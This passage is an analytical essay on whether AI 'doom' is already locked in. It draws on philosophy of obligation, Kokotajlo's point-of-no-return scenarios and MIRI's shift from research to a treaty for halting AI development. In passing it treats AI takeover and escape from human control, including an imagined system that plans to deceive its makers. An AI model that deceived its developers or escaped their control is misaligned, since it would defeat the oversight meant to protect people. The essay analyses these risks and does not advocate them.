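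Philosophers have argued over how predictable failures affect what people ought to do. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. She is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would never get round to it.

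Actualists think she ought to decline because of what she would actually do if she agreed, while possibilists think she ought to agree because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Both can accept that she is able to review the paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can agree completely about which actions are within her power and differ over which of those actions are relevant to her obligations. On both views, therefore, it is nearly certain that she won't do a first-rate job, but that outcome is not locked in.

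Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, make the same point in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). The professor ought to say no because she would not write the review if she said yes. But she can say yes and write it, and if she did, the prediction that she would fail to write it would be false. That prediction is true only because of what she would choose, so it is not an obstacle to her, but the asteroid's path would be an obstacle whatever anybody chose.

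Someone who is sure that governments would abandon a halt can therefore use actualism to argue for a different policy, but not to show that doom is locked in. A friend who knew the professor well would tell her to decline, and an adviser who expected a treaty to collapse might reasonably prefer a weaker agreement that would last. Possibilists can accept this advice too. They say that the professor ought to agree and do the work, but that, given that she won't do it, she ought to decline.

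No single government would carry out a long halt from start to finish, so whether humanity can do it depends on which of two accounts of ability from the philosophers' debate we use. On one, an agent can do something if each step is available when its time comes. On the other, an agent can do something later only if wanting it now would be enough to make it happen. The professor can write the review in the step-by-step sense but not in the other, because nothing she intends today will make her write it next week. Similarly, a government can sign a treaty now and its successors can keep it, but it can't guarantee that they will. The step-by-step sense suits the definition of lock-in better, because "humanity" includes later governments as well as present ones.

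Critics may feel that this sets too low a bar for saying that someone "can" do something. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* notes that actualists and possibilists usually write as if there were a fact about what a person would do in any situation. Nobody knows such facts about governments. The article *Probabilism* defends a third view, for cases where the future is still open. In practice, people have to work with the probability that a government will keep its word, and a probability near zero can seem almost the same as impossibility.

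*Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* replies directly to Estlund. It starts from his own account of ability and argues that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands when people have made a sincere effort to overcome it. If ministers tried hard to keep a treaty alive and their parliaments still lost interest each time, it would be odd to insist that only unwillingness stood in the way. Estlund himself concedes that a proposal for an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will tend to behave, and an international halt is a proposal for an institution.

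These objections are good reasons to care about the forecast, but the forecast and the claim of lock-in are still different. A person who thinks that governments could stop AI but almost certainly won't can say so by setting q near 0 and r near 1. If they say doom is locked in, listeners won't know whether the speaker has found a physical barrier or is predicting a political failure. The difference matters because political will can change. Estlund points out that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives around them, and a change in those may be enough to make a government act when argument alone had failed.

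### Irreversible and unavoidable

Climate scientists have had to correct a similar confusion. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013), a short article in *Science*, discusses two findings that people had misread. One was a calculation of how much further warming would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air stayed at its current level. The calculation assumed continued emissions, because the oceans and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide and the concentration stays level only if people keep emitting it. Many readers missed this assumption and took the "warming in the pipeline" to be inevitable however fast emissions fell.

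Other studies had shown that the warming past emissions have already caused will last at least 1,000 years. Matthews and Solomon reply that the irreversibility of past changes "does not mean that further warming is unavoidable"; people can still decide how much more to cause.

Both mistakes have close parallels in the debate about AI. Someone who hears that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may overlook the condition that somebody has to build it, just as readers of the climate research overlooked an assumption. Someone who hears that "there would be no going back" may confuse permanence with inevitability. Doom is permanent by definition, so its permanence doesn't show whether people can prevent it.

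A claim of lock-in must also name the outcome. According to Axios, some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. If collapse became unavoidable while people could still prevent extinction, "doom is locked in" would be true under the broader definition but false under the narrower one.

### The point of no return

Doom is locked in when no course of action open to humanity leaves a fair chance of survival. The point of no return is the moment this becomes true, and a person's q is their probability that this moment has already passed.

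The point of no return can come before the disaster. Suppose a bus is heading for a cliff at 20 metres a second, the road is too narrow for it to turn, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the driver first brakes 30 metres from the edge, the bus will go over two seconds later, still moving at 10 metres a second. The passengers are unhurt during those two seconds, but it is already too late to stop the bus. With brakes twice as strong, it would need only 20 metres to stop, so the point of no return depends on the brakes as well as on where the cliff is.

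The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. He argues that people planning their careers should worry less about the day an AI takes control than about the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, which could come years earlier. Training that takes ten years to become useful is of little help if the chance to influence events disappears in five.

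He gives three examples of how this might happen. In the first, a company has an unreleased superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, and competitors who can't be persuaded in time are about to build and release their own. In the second, weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the danger seriously.

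All three examples involve people who refuse to act on a warning. The competitors could decide not to release their systems and the governments could decide to listen, so doom would not be locked in for humanity as a whole, even if the people giving the warnings could do nothing more. Kokotajlo defines his point of no return by what risk reducers can do, which makes sense for somebody choosing a career. Saying that we have passed that point is a weaker claim than saying that every government and company acting together would fail. His definition also concerns whether risk reducers can change the risk, not how large it is. People facing the asteroid would have been past his point of no return from the start, though they would probably survive.

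The same problem affects the idea of a "soft" point of no return, which a commenter discusses under the forum post *ai timelines and points of no return*. This is the stage at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but no longer have the political will to do so. The commenter asks how political will can have a point of no return when it comes and goes. The objection is sound, because a government that refuses to act this year may act next year, whereas a patient in the medical model never leaves a dead end after entering it. A loss of will becomes a point of no return only if it lasts until acting is no longer physically possible.

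In Gardels's report of the interview, Russell describes another early threshold, the moment when the time left before AI escapes human control becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to control it. He says that most people he talks to think this moment has passed. Passing it means that humanity will fail if AI development and research on control both continue at their present pace. Doom would not yet be locked in, because governments could change that pace. If loss of control were five years away and a solution fifteen, a halt to AI development that began now and lasted more than ten years would give researchers enough time.

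There may also be no single day on which everything is lost. Kokotajlo allows that influence could disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In the medical model, the probability of doom under the best remaining plan might rise from 20% to 50% and then to 90% before it came close to 1. Someone who said at 90% that doom was locked in would be wrong, even though humanity would have wasted most of its chances to avoid it.

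It would be hard to notice when doom became locked in. Fatemi and colleagues trained their system on the records of many patients, some of whom had died, and its estimates showed serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors were recorded as responding. There are no comparable records of civilisations that built superintelligence, so anyone who says that humanity has passed the point of no return on AI has to argue from a theory of what the technology will do and what every government and company could still do about it.

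## What MIRI has predicted and what it has asked for

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable", which sounds like a claim that doom was already locked in. In November 2025 his colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that they believed could still stop anyone from building superintelligence. If a treaty could have worked in 2025, one could presumably have worked in 2022 too, when AI was weaker and there were fewer chips to track. So either Yudkowsky was wrong in 2022, his colleagues were wrong in 2025, or he did not mean exactly what he wrote.

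### Estimates before 2022

In 2014, before Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director, the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Rob Bensinger, who recalled the figure in 2022, was not certain that the newspaper had paraphrased Soares accurately. Even if it had, the figure doesn't imply a p(doom) of 95%, because humanity might also survive by never building such a system.

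According to Bensinger, Soares then became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the cooperative mood and by how well some of the key people understood the problem. He gave humanity a double-digit percentage chance, but lowered it when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. So at least part of his pessimism was a forecast about how people would behave.

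In 2017 MIRI began a new set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering than its earlier mathematical work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He published the 44 replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). One asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The other asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing or optimising what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer to the second question was 30%. The five respondents from MIRI answered 66%,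 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, an average of 80%.

People often cite these five numbers as MIRI's p(doom), but the question did not mention extinction. One respondent complained that the wording could cover a future far better than the present but worse than it might have been. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and he warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. The five answers vary widely. Three of the five people gave at least a 30% chance that misaligned AI would not ruin the future, so they did not think doom was locked in.

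In the question about research, Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with that of a similar world that put a huge effort into safety, for example by giving ten thousand well-coordinated researchers the equivalent of 200 years to work before anyone built AGI. A high answer therefore meant that enough work would have made the difference. One person answered 98% to this question and 96% to the other. This person was about as pessimistic as a forecaster can be, but blamed humanity for doing too little. The answers don't show that the person thought doom was avoidable in practice, though, because Bensinger's imaginary researchers were computer emulations of human brains, which nobody can make.

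At this time Yudkowsky did not expect governments to help. In a discussion in September 2021, he said he had written fiction about a world so well coordinated that it shut down all progress in its computing industry, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He said humanity had a technical problem, given any level of coordination he thought remotely plausible.

### The "Death With Dignity" post

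On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote in its opening summary that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should concentrate on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky supports this with an imagined scene. Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying what goes on inside neural networks, has made enough progress for somebody at DeepMind to warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a version that would not do the same. They carry on because the warning is speculative and other companies are close behind.

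In this scene, the staff do not know how to build a safe system, and the managers could shut the project down but choose not to. On the definition used here, doom would be locked in only if shutting the project down would not have prevented it.

A few paragraphs later Yudkowsky argues that it would not. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, he writes, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world about a year later. He adds that the problem isn't primarily a social and political one of getting people to listen. The Facebook example is the closest the post comes to arguing for lock-in, but it covers only a case in which two companies stop and a third doesn't. He doesn't ask what would happen if governments stopped Facebook as well. His remark from the previous September suggests that he left that case out because he was sure it would never arise. If so, his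 use of "unattainable" rested partly on a forecast of what governments would choose.

The post's numbers can't be taken literally either. Yudkowsky writes that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", but he counts such a doubling as progress. Doubling a chance of exactly zero would change nothing, so he must have meant a chance so small that it rounds to zero. Elsewhere in the post he imagines an alignment scheme whose chance of success looks more like 0.1% than 0. This shows that he was not certain of doom, though a chance that small may still count as negligible.

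In most of the rest of the post, Yudkowsky answers questions from an imaginary reader. The first is whether dying with dignity means accepting the certainty of death and not childishly fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, and asks how that would improve Earth's odds of survival. He says he is taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, having fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, but that anyone who fights a little longer adds a little to humanity's dignity. Since he measured dignity by the log odds of survival, this implies that effort still helps.

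People who defend MIRI against the charge of fatalism can fairly cite this answer, because in it Yudkowsky plainly rejects giving up. But he doesn't take back the claim that survival is unattainable. People can keep working toward a goal they believe is out of reach, in case they are mistaken, so their persistence tells us little about how likely they think success is.

In another passage, Yudkowsky allows that humanity could survive, but his hope depends on his being wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes the problem easier. He writes that a serious effort would put people in a better position to benefit if he is wrong in this way. When he asks himself whether enough dignity might mean that we don't die at all, he answers "In principle, yes", but tells readers not to set their hearts on it.

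That passage is consistent with believing that doom is very probably locked in, while admitting that this might be wrong. It is also consistent with believing that people could still prevent doom but almost certainly won't try. In the earlier notation, q is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, and the post contains too little to tell which applies.

The post's April Fool's Day date added to the confusion. At the start of the last group of questions, the imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. When the reader asks which of these worlds to believe in, he tells them to work out what is true. A reader in April 2022 could reasonably have finished the post without knowing whether he meant any of it.

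### Bensinger's explanation

Some readers were confused and alarmed, and one reply to the post called the aim of dying with dignity "tantamount to giving up". Bensinger wrote a long comment to clarify the post, which he said Yudkowsky and Soares had both read and endorsed. As far as he knew, the only jokes in the post were the title and the reply about April Fool's Day. The title was a joke because neither believing in a high probability of doom nor adopting a frame of mind is a strategy.

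Bensinger then listed several things that readers might take the post to mean, with a verdict on each.

| Possible meaning | Bensinger's verdict |
|---|---|
| The largest group among MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thinks humanity's chance of success is very low | True |
| Everyone on the research team thinks the chance is very low, say below 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
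| MIRI has given up on reducing existential risk from AI | False |
| MIRI will refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improves | False |

Bensinger based his second verdict on the answers that five MIRI staff gave to the 2021 survey. He also said that Yudkowsky's "0%" was not strictly literal, because Yudkowsky writes all his posts colloquially. In a later reply to a reader, Bensinger said that "miracle", Yudkowsky's word for whatever might still save humanity, meant a surprise that showed part of Yudkowsky's model to be wrong in a helpful direction, not an event of negligible probability.

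The comment denying that MIRI has given up is detailed, the two people best placed to correct it approved it, and MIRI's later work is consistent with it. Without that support, the denial would be weak evidence, because an organisation that relies on donors and recruits has an obvious reason to deny giving up.

However, Bensinger also wrote that, apart from the two jokes, the post honestly states Yudkowsky's views with no more hyperbole than usual. "Survival is unattainable" is in the part he vouched for, and he never explained it separately. If "0%" was shorthand for "very low", "unattainable" was probably shorthand for "not something we should expect to attain", but that is an inference from the rest of his comment.

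In his later reply, Bensinger also said he would mainly recommend thinking more clearly, helping others understand the situation, resolving disagreements, trying new approaches to alignment, and building teams that could exploit a breakthrough. He did not list any treaty or law. Yudkowsky was dismissive of policy in the same discussion. When a commenter argued that policy had a better than even chance of working if people seriously tried it, Yudkowsky proposed that they first get a ban on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, and then move on to the much harder problem of AGI.

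### From research to policy

Less than a year later, Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide ban. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed it. He thought that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

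His prediction in the article is conditional. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* quotes the central sentence, where he expects that if people build a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that literally everyone on Earth will die. In another passage, which Futurism quotes, he allows that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

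He therefore wanted the ban to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. In the passages reproduced in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asks governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods become more efficient. He writes that if a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

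Yudkowsky also explained why he was making the case in public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This had given him "a tiny flash of hope". He was still far from confident, and wrote that if governments adopted the whole policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened and there was now a chance.

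MIRI as an organisation changed in the same way. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy update that put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the technology far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field at short notice.

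Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its efforts to explain the danger had gone better than it expected. Until recently, he wrote, it had placed much more hope in technical work, because a treaty would so obviously be difficult to negotiate and enforce. But Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, the heads of several AI companies had signed a statement about extinction, and the leader of the US Senate had opened a meeting by asking the guests for their p(doom).

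The update is still not very optimistic. Bourgon called the new openness "a glimmer of hope" and said the situation looked a little less bleak than a year earlier, but he thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity and every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and should not count on much success with regulation in the next one to three years.

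MIRI wanted the halt to end eventually. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people shouldn't attempt the alignment problem at their present level of intelligence. They hoped humans would first enhance their own minds and then solve it.

### The book and the draft agreement

MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument of the TIME article at length. Its thesis is narrower than its title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the book as claiming that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if somebody built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The claim does not cover a superintelligence built after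 decades of successful alignment research.

The book's proposal follows from that condition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable, and would restart it only in some distant future when the prospects look better. They also recall, in a passage quoted in another *Book Review* on LessWrong, that MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder. They list this among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with ambivalence or regret.

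Scher and his three co-authors, all members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted an agreement for a halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it because most of the leading AI companies are there, and would form an executive council that other powerful states could join later. The aim is for every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

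The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train an AI system.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These limits are low enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the agreement would allow specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars.

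Enforcing the limits depends on finding the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Intelligence services and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections, and officials would track each new chip from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing AI systems or training new ones. Because the two leading powers don't trust each other, each could also do its own checks.

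The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better methods can replace computing power. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. Governments would ban research aimed at more capable general AI, or at methods that would make cheating easier. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

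Members would first refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed outside the agreement. Diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions would follow. If those failed, members could use further means to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues are vague about this last step in their summary of the agreement, whereas Yudkowsky had written of airstrikes.

The restrictions could last for decades. Governments might lift them once alignment researchers had a long record of solving problems and the field agreed on which methods worked. Scher and colleagues would also want strong protection against misuse and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They list serious drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of America's lead and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They argue that readers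 need not share MIRI's pessimism, because a 10% chance of extinction, which many experts accept, would be enough to justify the agreement.

In the summary, they say they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, and add that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. This implies that doom is not locked in, even though they don't expect governments to act soon.

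Scher and colleagues may be too confident that their proposed agreement could prevent superintelligence. Nobody has tried to find every large group of AI chips in the world, and they admit that secret government projects might defeat the agreement and that its success is hard to predict. Even if it prevented superintelligence for some years, long-term survival would depend on researchers using that time well. Their assessment may also be out of date, since they warned that delay would let chips spread more widely and training methods improve, and almost a year has passed since then. Still, to show that doom is not locked in, they need only a fair chance that the plan would work, and none of the weaknesses they describe suggests that the chance is negligible.

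### Statements from 2026

Yudkowsky has since argued for the halt in more detail. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he writes that the extermination of humanity "should be prevented if possible" and that there ought to be a law. He proposes that governments gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

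In most of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that violence by individuals would be useless as well as wrong. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, he would lose his job and someone else would run it. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks a law that applied everywhere could stop the research, and compares it to nuclear non-proliferation agreements, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility.

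He had already argued in 2022 that companies are replaceable, when he predicted that Facebook would carry on if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped. He used the argument then to show that getting people to listen would not be enough, and by 2026 he was using it to show that a halt must cover everyone. He also now treats a rule for all companies and countries as something governments could bring about.

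He also answers critics who accuse him of wanting to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. He had written about states using force to protect a ban already in place. If North Korea built a secret data centre, he would want the United States and China to warn it first and to use conventional missiles only if diplomacy failed, and he sees no reason to use nuclear weapons. He writes more warmly about politicians than he used to. When the backers of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that an AI in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on chip exports, and he writes that he was amazed his words might have had any effect.

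In an interview that the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) published in September, Soares says the book's title is a warning, not a certainty. He compares it to saying that we will die if our bus goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he says, but it is common sense to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. He also points out that the title begins with "if", and that nobody has to build superintelligence.

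The comparison covers both parts of MIRI's position. The tree stands for the small chance of surviving superintelligence, and the brakes stand for the chance of not building it. Soares told Exame that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to stop any company or other country from building superintelligence on its own. The two countries would have to treat advanced chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He doesn't think there are decades left for negotiation, but he notes that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis. The recent signs that encourage him include American export controls on Anthropic's models and a remark by Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology.

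None of this means that Soares expects the brakes to work, since he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%.

### Contradiction, change of mind or loose wording

The simplest explanation of this record is that MIRI contradicted itself. Taken literally, "survival is unattainable" implies that no plan could work, including a treaty, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues said that a treaty could work. Critics who compare the two statements are right that they conflict.

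It is less clear that MIRI itself held conflicting positions. Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 post, and Scher's team wrote the agreement more than three years later. People in one organisation may disagree or learn something in that time. Only the post's title presented it as MIRI's policy, and Bensinger said the title was a joke. The texts also do not show anybody at MIRI telling the public that nothing could help while asking governments to act. By the time MIRI was campaigning for a halt, it said that catastrophe would follow if anyone built superintelligence and that governments could prevent this.

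Another explanation is that MIRI changed its mind about political action. This has the best direct support, because Bourgon said so in 2024 and gave the reasons. It also fits the earlier texts. Yudkowsky had remarked that Earth would never shut down its computing industry and suggested that people try an easier ban first, and Bensinger's recommendations did not include a treaty. MIRI had made larger reversals before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would make a machine more moral. They turned to the alignment problem around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong.

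MIRI's leaders could change their minds about politics without changing their overall forecast much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in early 2022 they gave technical research a 1% chance of saving humanity and a treaty 0.5%, and that by 2024 they gave research 0.5% and a treaty 2%. The total chance would have risen only from 1.5% to 2.5%, but a treaty would have become four times as promising as research. An organisation that believed this would sound almost as gloomy as before but would reassign most of its staff. That matches what observers saw. Lawfare, discussing the book, describes Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable since 2022. Yudkowsky said in a later exchange that he was still no great optimist about policy, and that there was just nothing else left.

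Even if the chance that a treaty prevents doom were only 2%, that would not mean doom was locked in. The 2% could come from a 4% chance that governments agree to the treaty and a 50% chance that it works if they do.

The remaining explanation is that MIRI's leaders thought all along that doom was very probable, and that Yudkowsky expressed this loosely in 2022. The main evidence is Bensinger's comment that "0%" was not literal, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. Bensinger's later explanation of "miracle" also supports this reading, though he did not say that the other two had approved it. This reading would also explain why a post that calls survival unattainable goes on to discuss how to make it more likely.

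"All along" is an exaggeration, though. Yudkowsky remembered a time when survival had seemed about as likely as not, and Soares was hopeful for a period after Puerto Rico. Loose wording also can't explain why MIRI moved its effort from research to policy, or why Yudkowsky began to ask for a ban that he had thought Earth would never adopt. The change of mind is needed to explain those shifts, but both explanations can be true. Yudkowsky could have overstated a very low estimate in 2022 and then revised his opinion of what governments might do.

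That combination fits the texts better than any single explanation, but Yudkowsky may have believed in April 2022 that even the best plan open to humanity had a negligible chance. If so, he did think, for a time, that doom was locked in. Bensinger's comment establishes that MIRI had not given up and that its leaders thought success very unlikely. Neither he nor Yudkowsky said then how likely humanity would have been to survive if every government had tried to stop AI development. Yudkowsky later answered that question, saying in 2023 that a worldwide ban would create "a chance" and in 2026 that it was the thing that could prevent extinction, but by then he had begun to take a ban seriously.

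## The argument that superintelligence will be built whatever anyone does

Anyone who shares MIRI's view of what superintelligence would do, but thinks that no ban could ever work, has a short argument that doom is locked in:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die.
2. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever anyone does.
3. Therefore everyone will die, whatever anyone does.

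The first premise alone is only a warning. The second adds that nobody can act on it.

### What the premises have to cover

The conclusion is about what happens "whatever anyone does", so both premises must hold under every course of action open to humanity. This makes the first premise harder to defend than it looks, because it must cover even a superintelligence built after a century of successful alignment research.

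MIRI doesn't go that far. In a September 2026 essay in the news outlet Zeteo, Nate Soares limits his prediction of extinction, as MIRI's book does, to AI built with "anything remotely like the current techniques". If this narrower claim replaces the first premise, the second must become that somebody will build superintelligence with something like current techniques, whatever anyone does. Evidence that superintelligence will be built some day does not support that, because it might be built only after a long halt in which researchers had solved alignment.

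Both premises also need to be nearly certain, so being very pessimistic about the technology and the politics isn't enough to justify the conclusion. Suppose that under the best available plan there is still a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and a 95% chance that it kills everyone if built. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves about a one-in-seven chance that it doesn't. Even if both figures were 99%, the chance of survival would be about 2%, which is small but arguably not negligible.

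### Who accepts which premise

MIRI accepts the narrower form of the first premise but now rejects the second, since it campaigns for a halt that it thinks could work. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) takes a similar position in stronger terms. It compares humanity in a world of vastly superhuman machines to an ant colony blown up by a stray shell at Verdun, and concludes that people must prevent anyone from building such machines.

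Some people who build AI, or look forward to it, hold the reverse combination. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four steps:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
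- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Only the first step of Sutton's argument bears on whether a halt is possible, and it is too weak to rule one out. Governments that disagree about almost everything can still agree to ban one thing, so their lack of a shared view of how to run the world doesn't show that they can't ban superintelligence. The second and third steps are forecasts about researchers that assume nobody will stop them.

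Sutton told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that he encourages people to think positively about it. Elsewhere he has been more optimistic. The National University of Singapore's NUS News reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and believes the outcome will be an "unalloyed good". At a conference in September 2025, he urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The abstract of another talk, Sutton's *The future of AI*, uses nearly the same words and calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

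Some of Sutton's disagreement with MIRI may be about values. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he said that AI agents might eventually become humanity's "successors" and that people should not resist their rise. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see such beings as offspring to be proud of or as something horrifying. If machines replaced humanity, Sutton might see a successful handover, while Soares would see the end of everything that mattered. Someone who accepted Sutton's four steps but thought succession would be a catastrophe would be close to believing that doom is locked in.

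The plainest defence of the second premise is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The essay claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The essay is about AI that can do every human job, which need not be superintelligent, but its reasoning would also apply to superintelligence.

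Barnett and colleagues welcome this future because they expect it to bring abundance and cures that greatly extend lives. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they have a commercial interest in people believing that somebody will do this work anyway. Keller, who agrees that technology largely shapes society, objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that they defend inevitability at length but support their optimism with only a paragraph and a half of possibilities. A reader could accept the argument for inevitability, reject the one for optimism and become a fatalist.

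Dario Amodei of Anthropic was less categorical. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. But he also believed humanity had the strength to come through, and saw a good chance that research on understanding and steering AI would succeed in time.

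None of these people asserts both premises. Kate Sarginson, a reader of the science news site Live Science, comes closer in a comment quoted in the site's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. She wrote "It is too late, thank God I am old" and added that she would not live to see the results of "this catastrophe", but she didn't say whether the catastrophe would be extinction.

| | What would happen if somebody built it? | Can anyone still prevent it? |
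|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Almost certain extinction, with current techniques | Yes |
| Borretti | Humanity loses control and perishes | Yes |
| Sutton | Could go well or badly, but he is hopeful | No |
| Barnett and colleagues (on full automation) | Great benefits | No, people can only delay it |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Grave risks, but a good chance of success | Probably not |
| Sarginson | A catastrophe | No |

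### Rival companies and rival states

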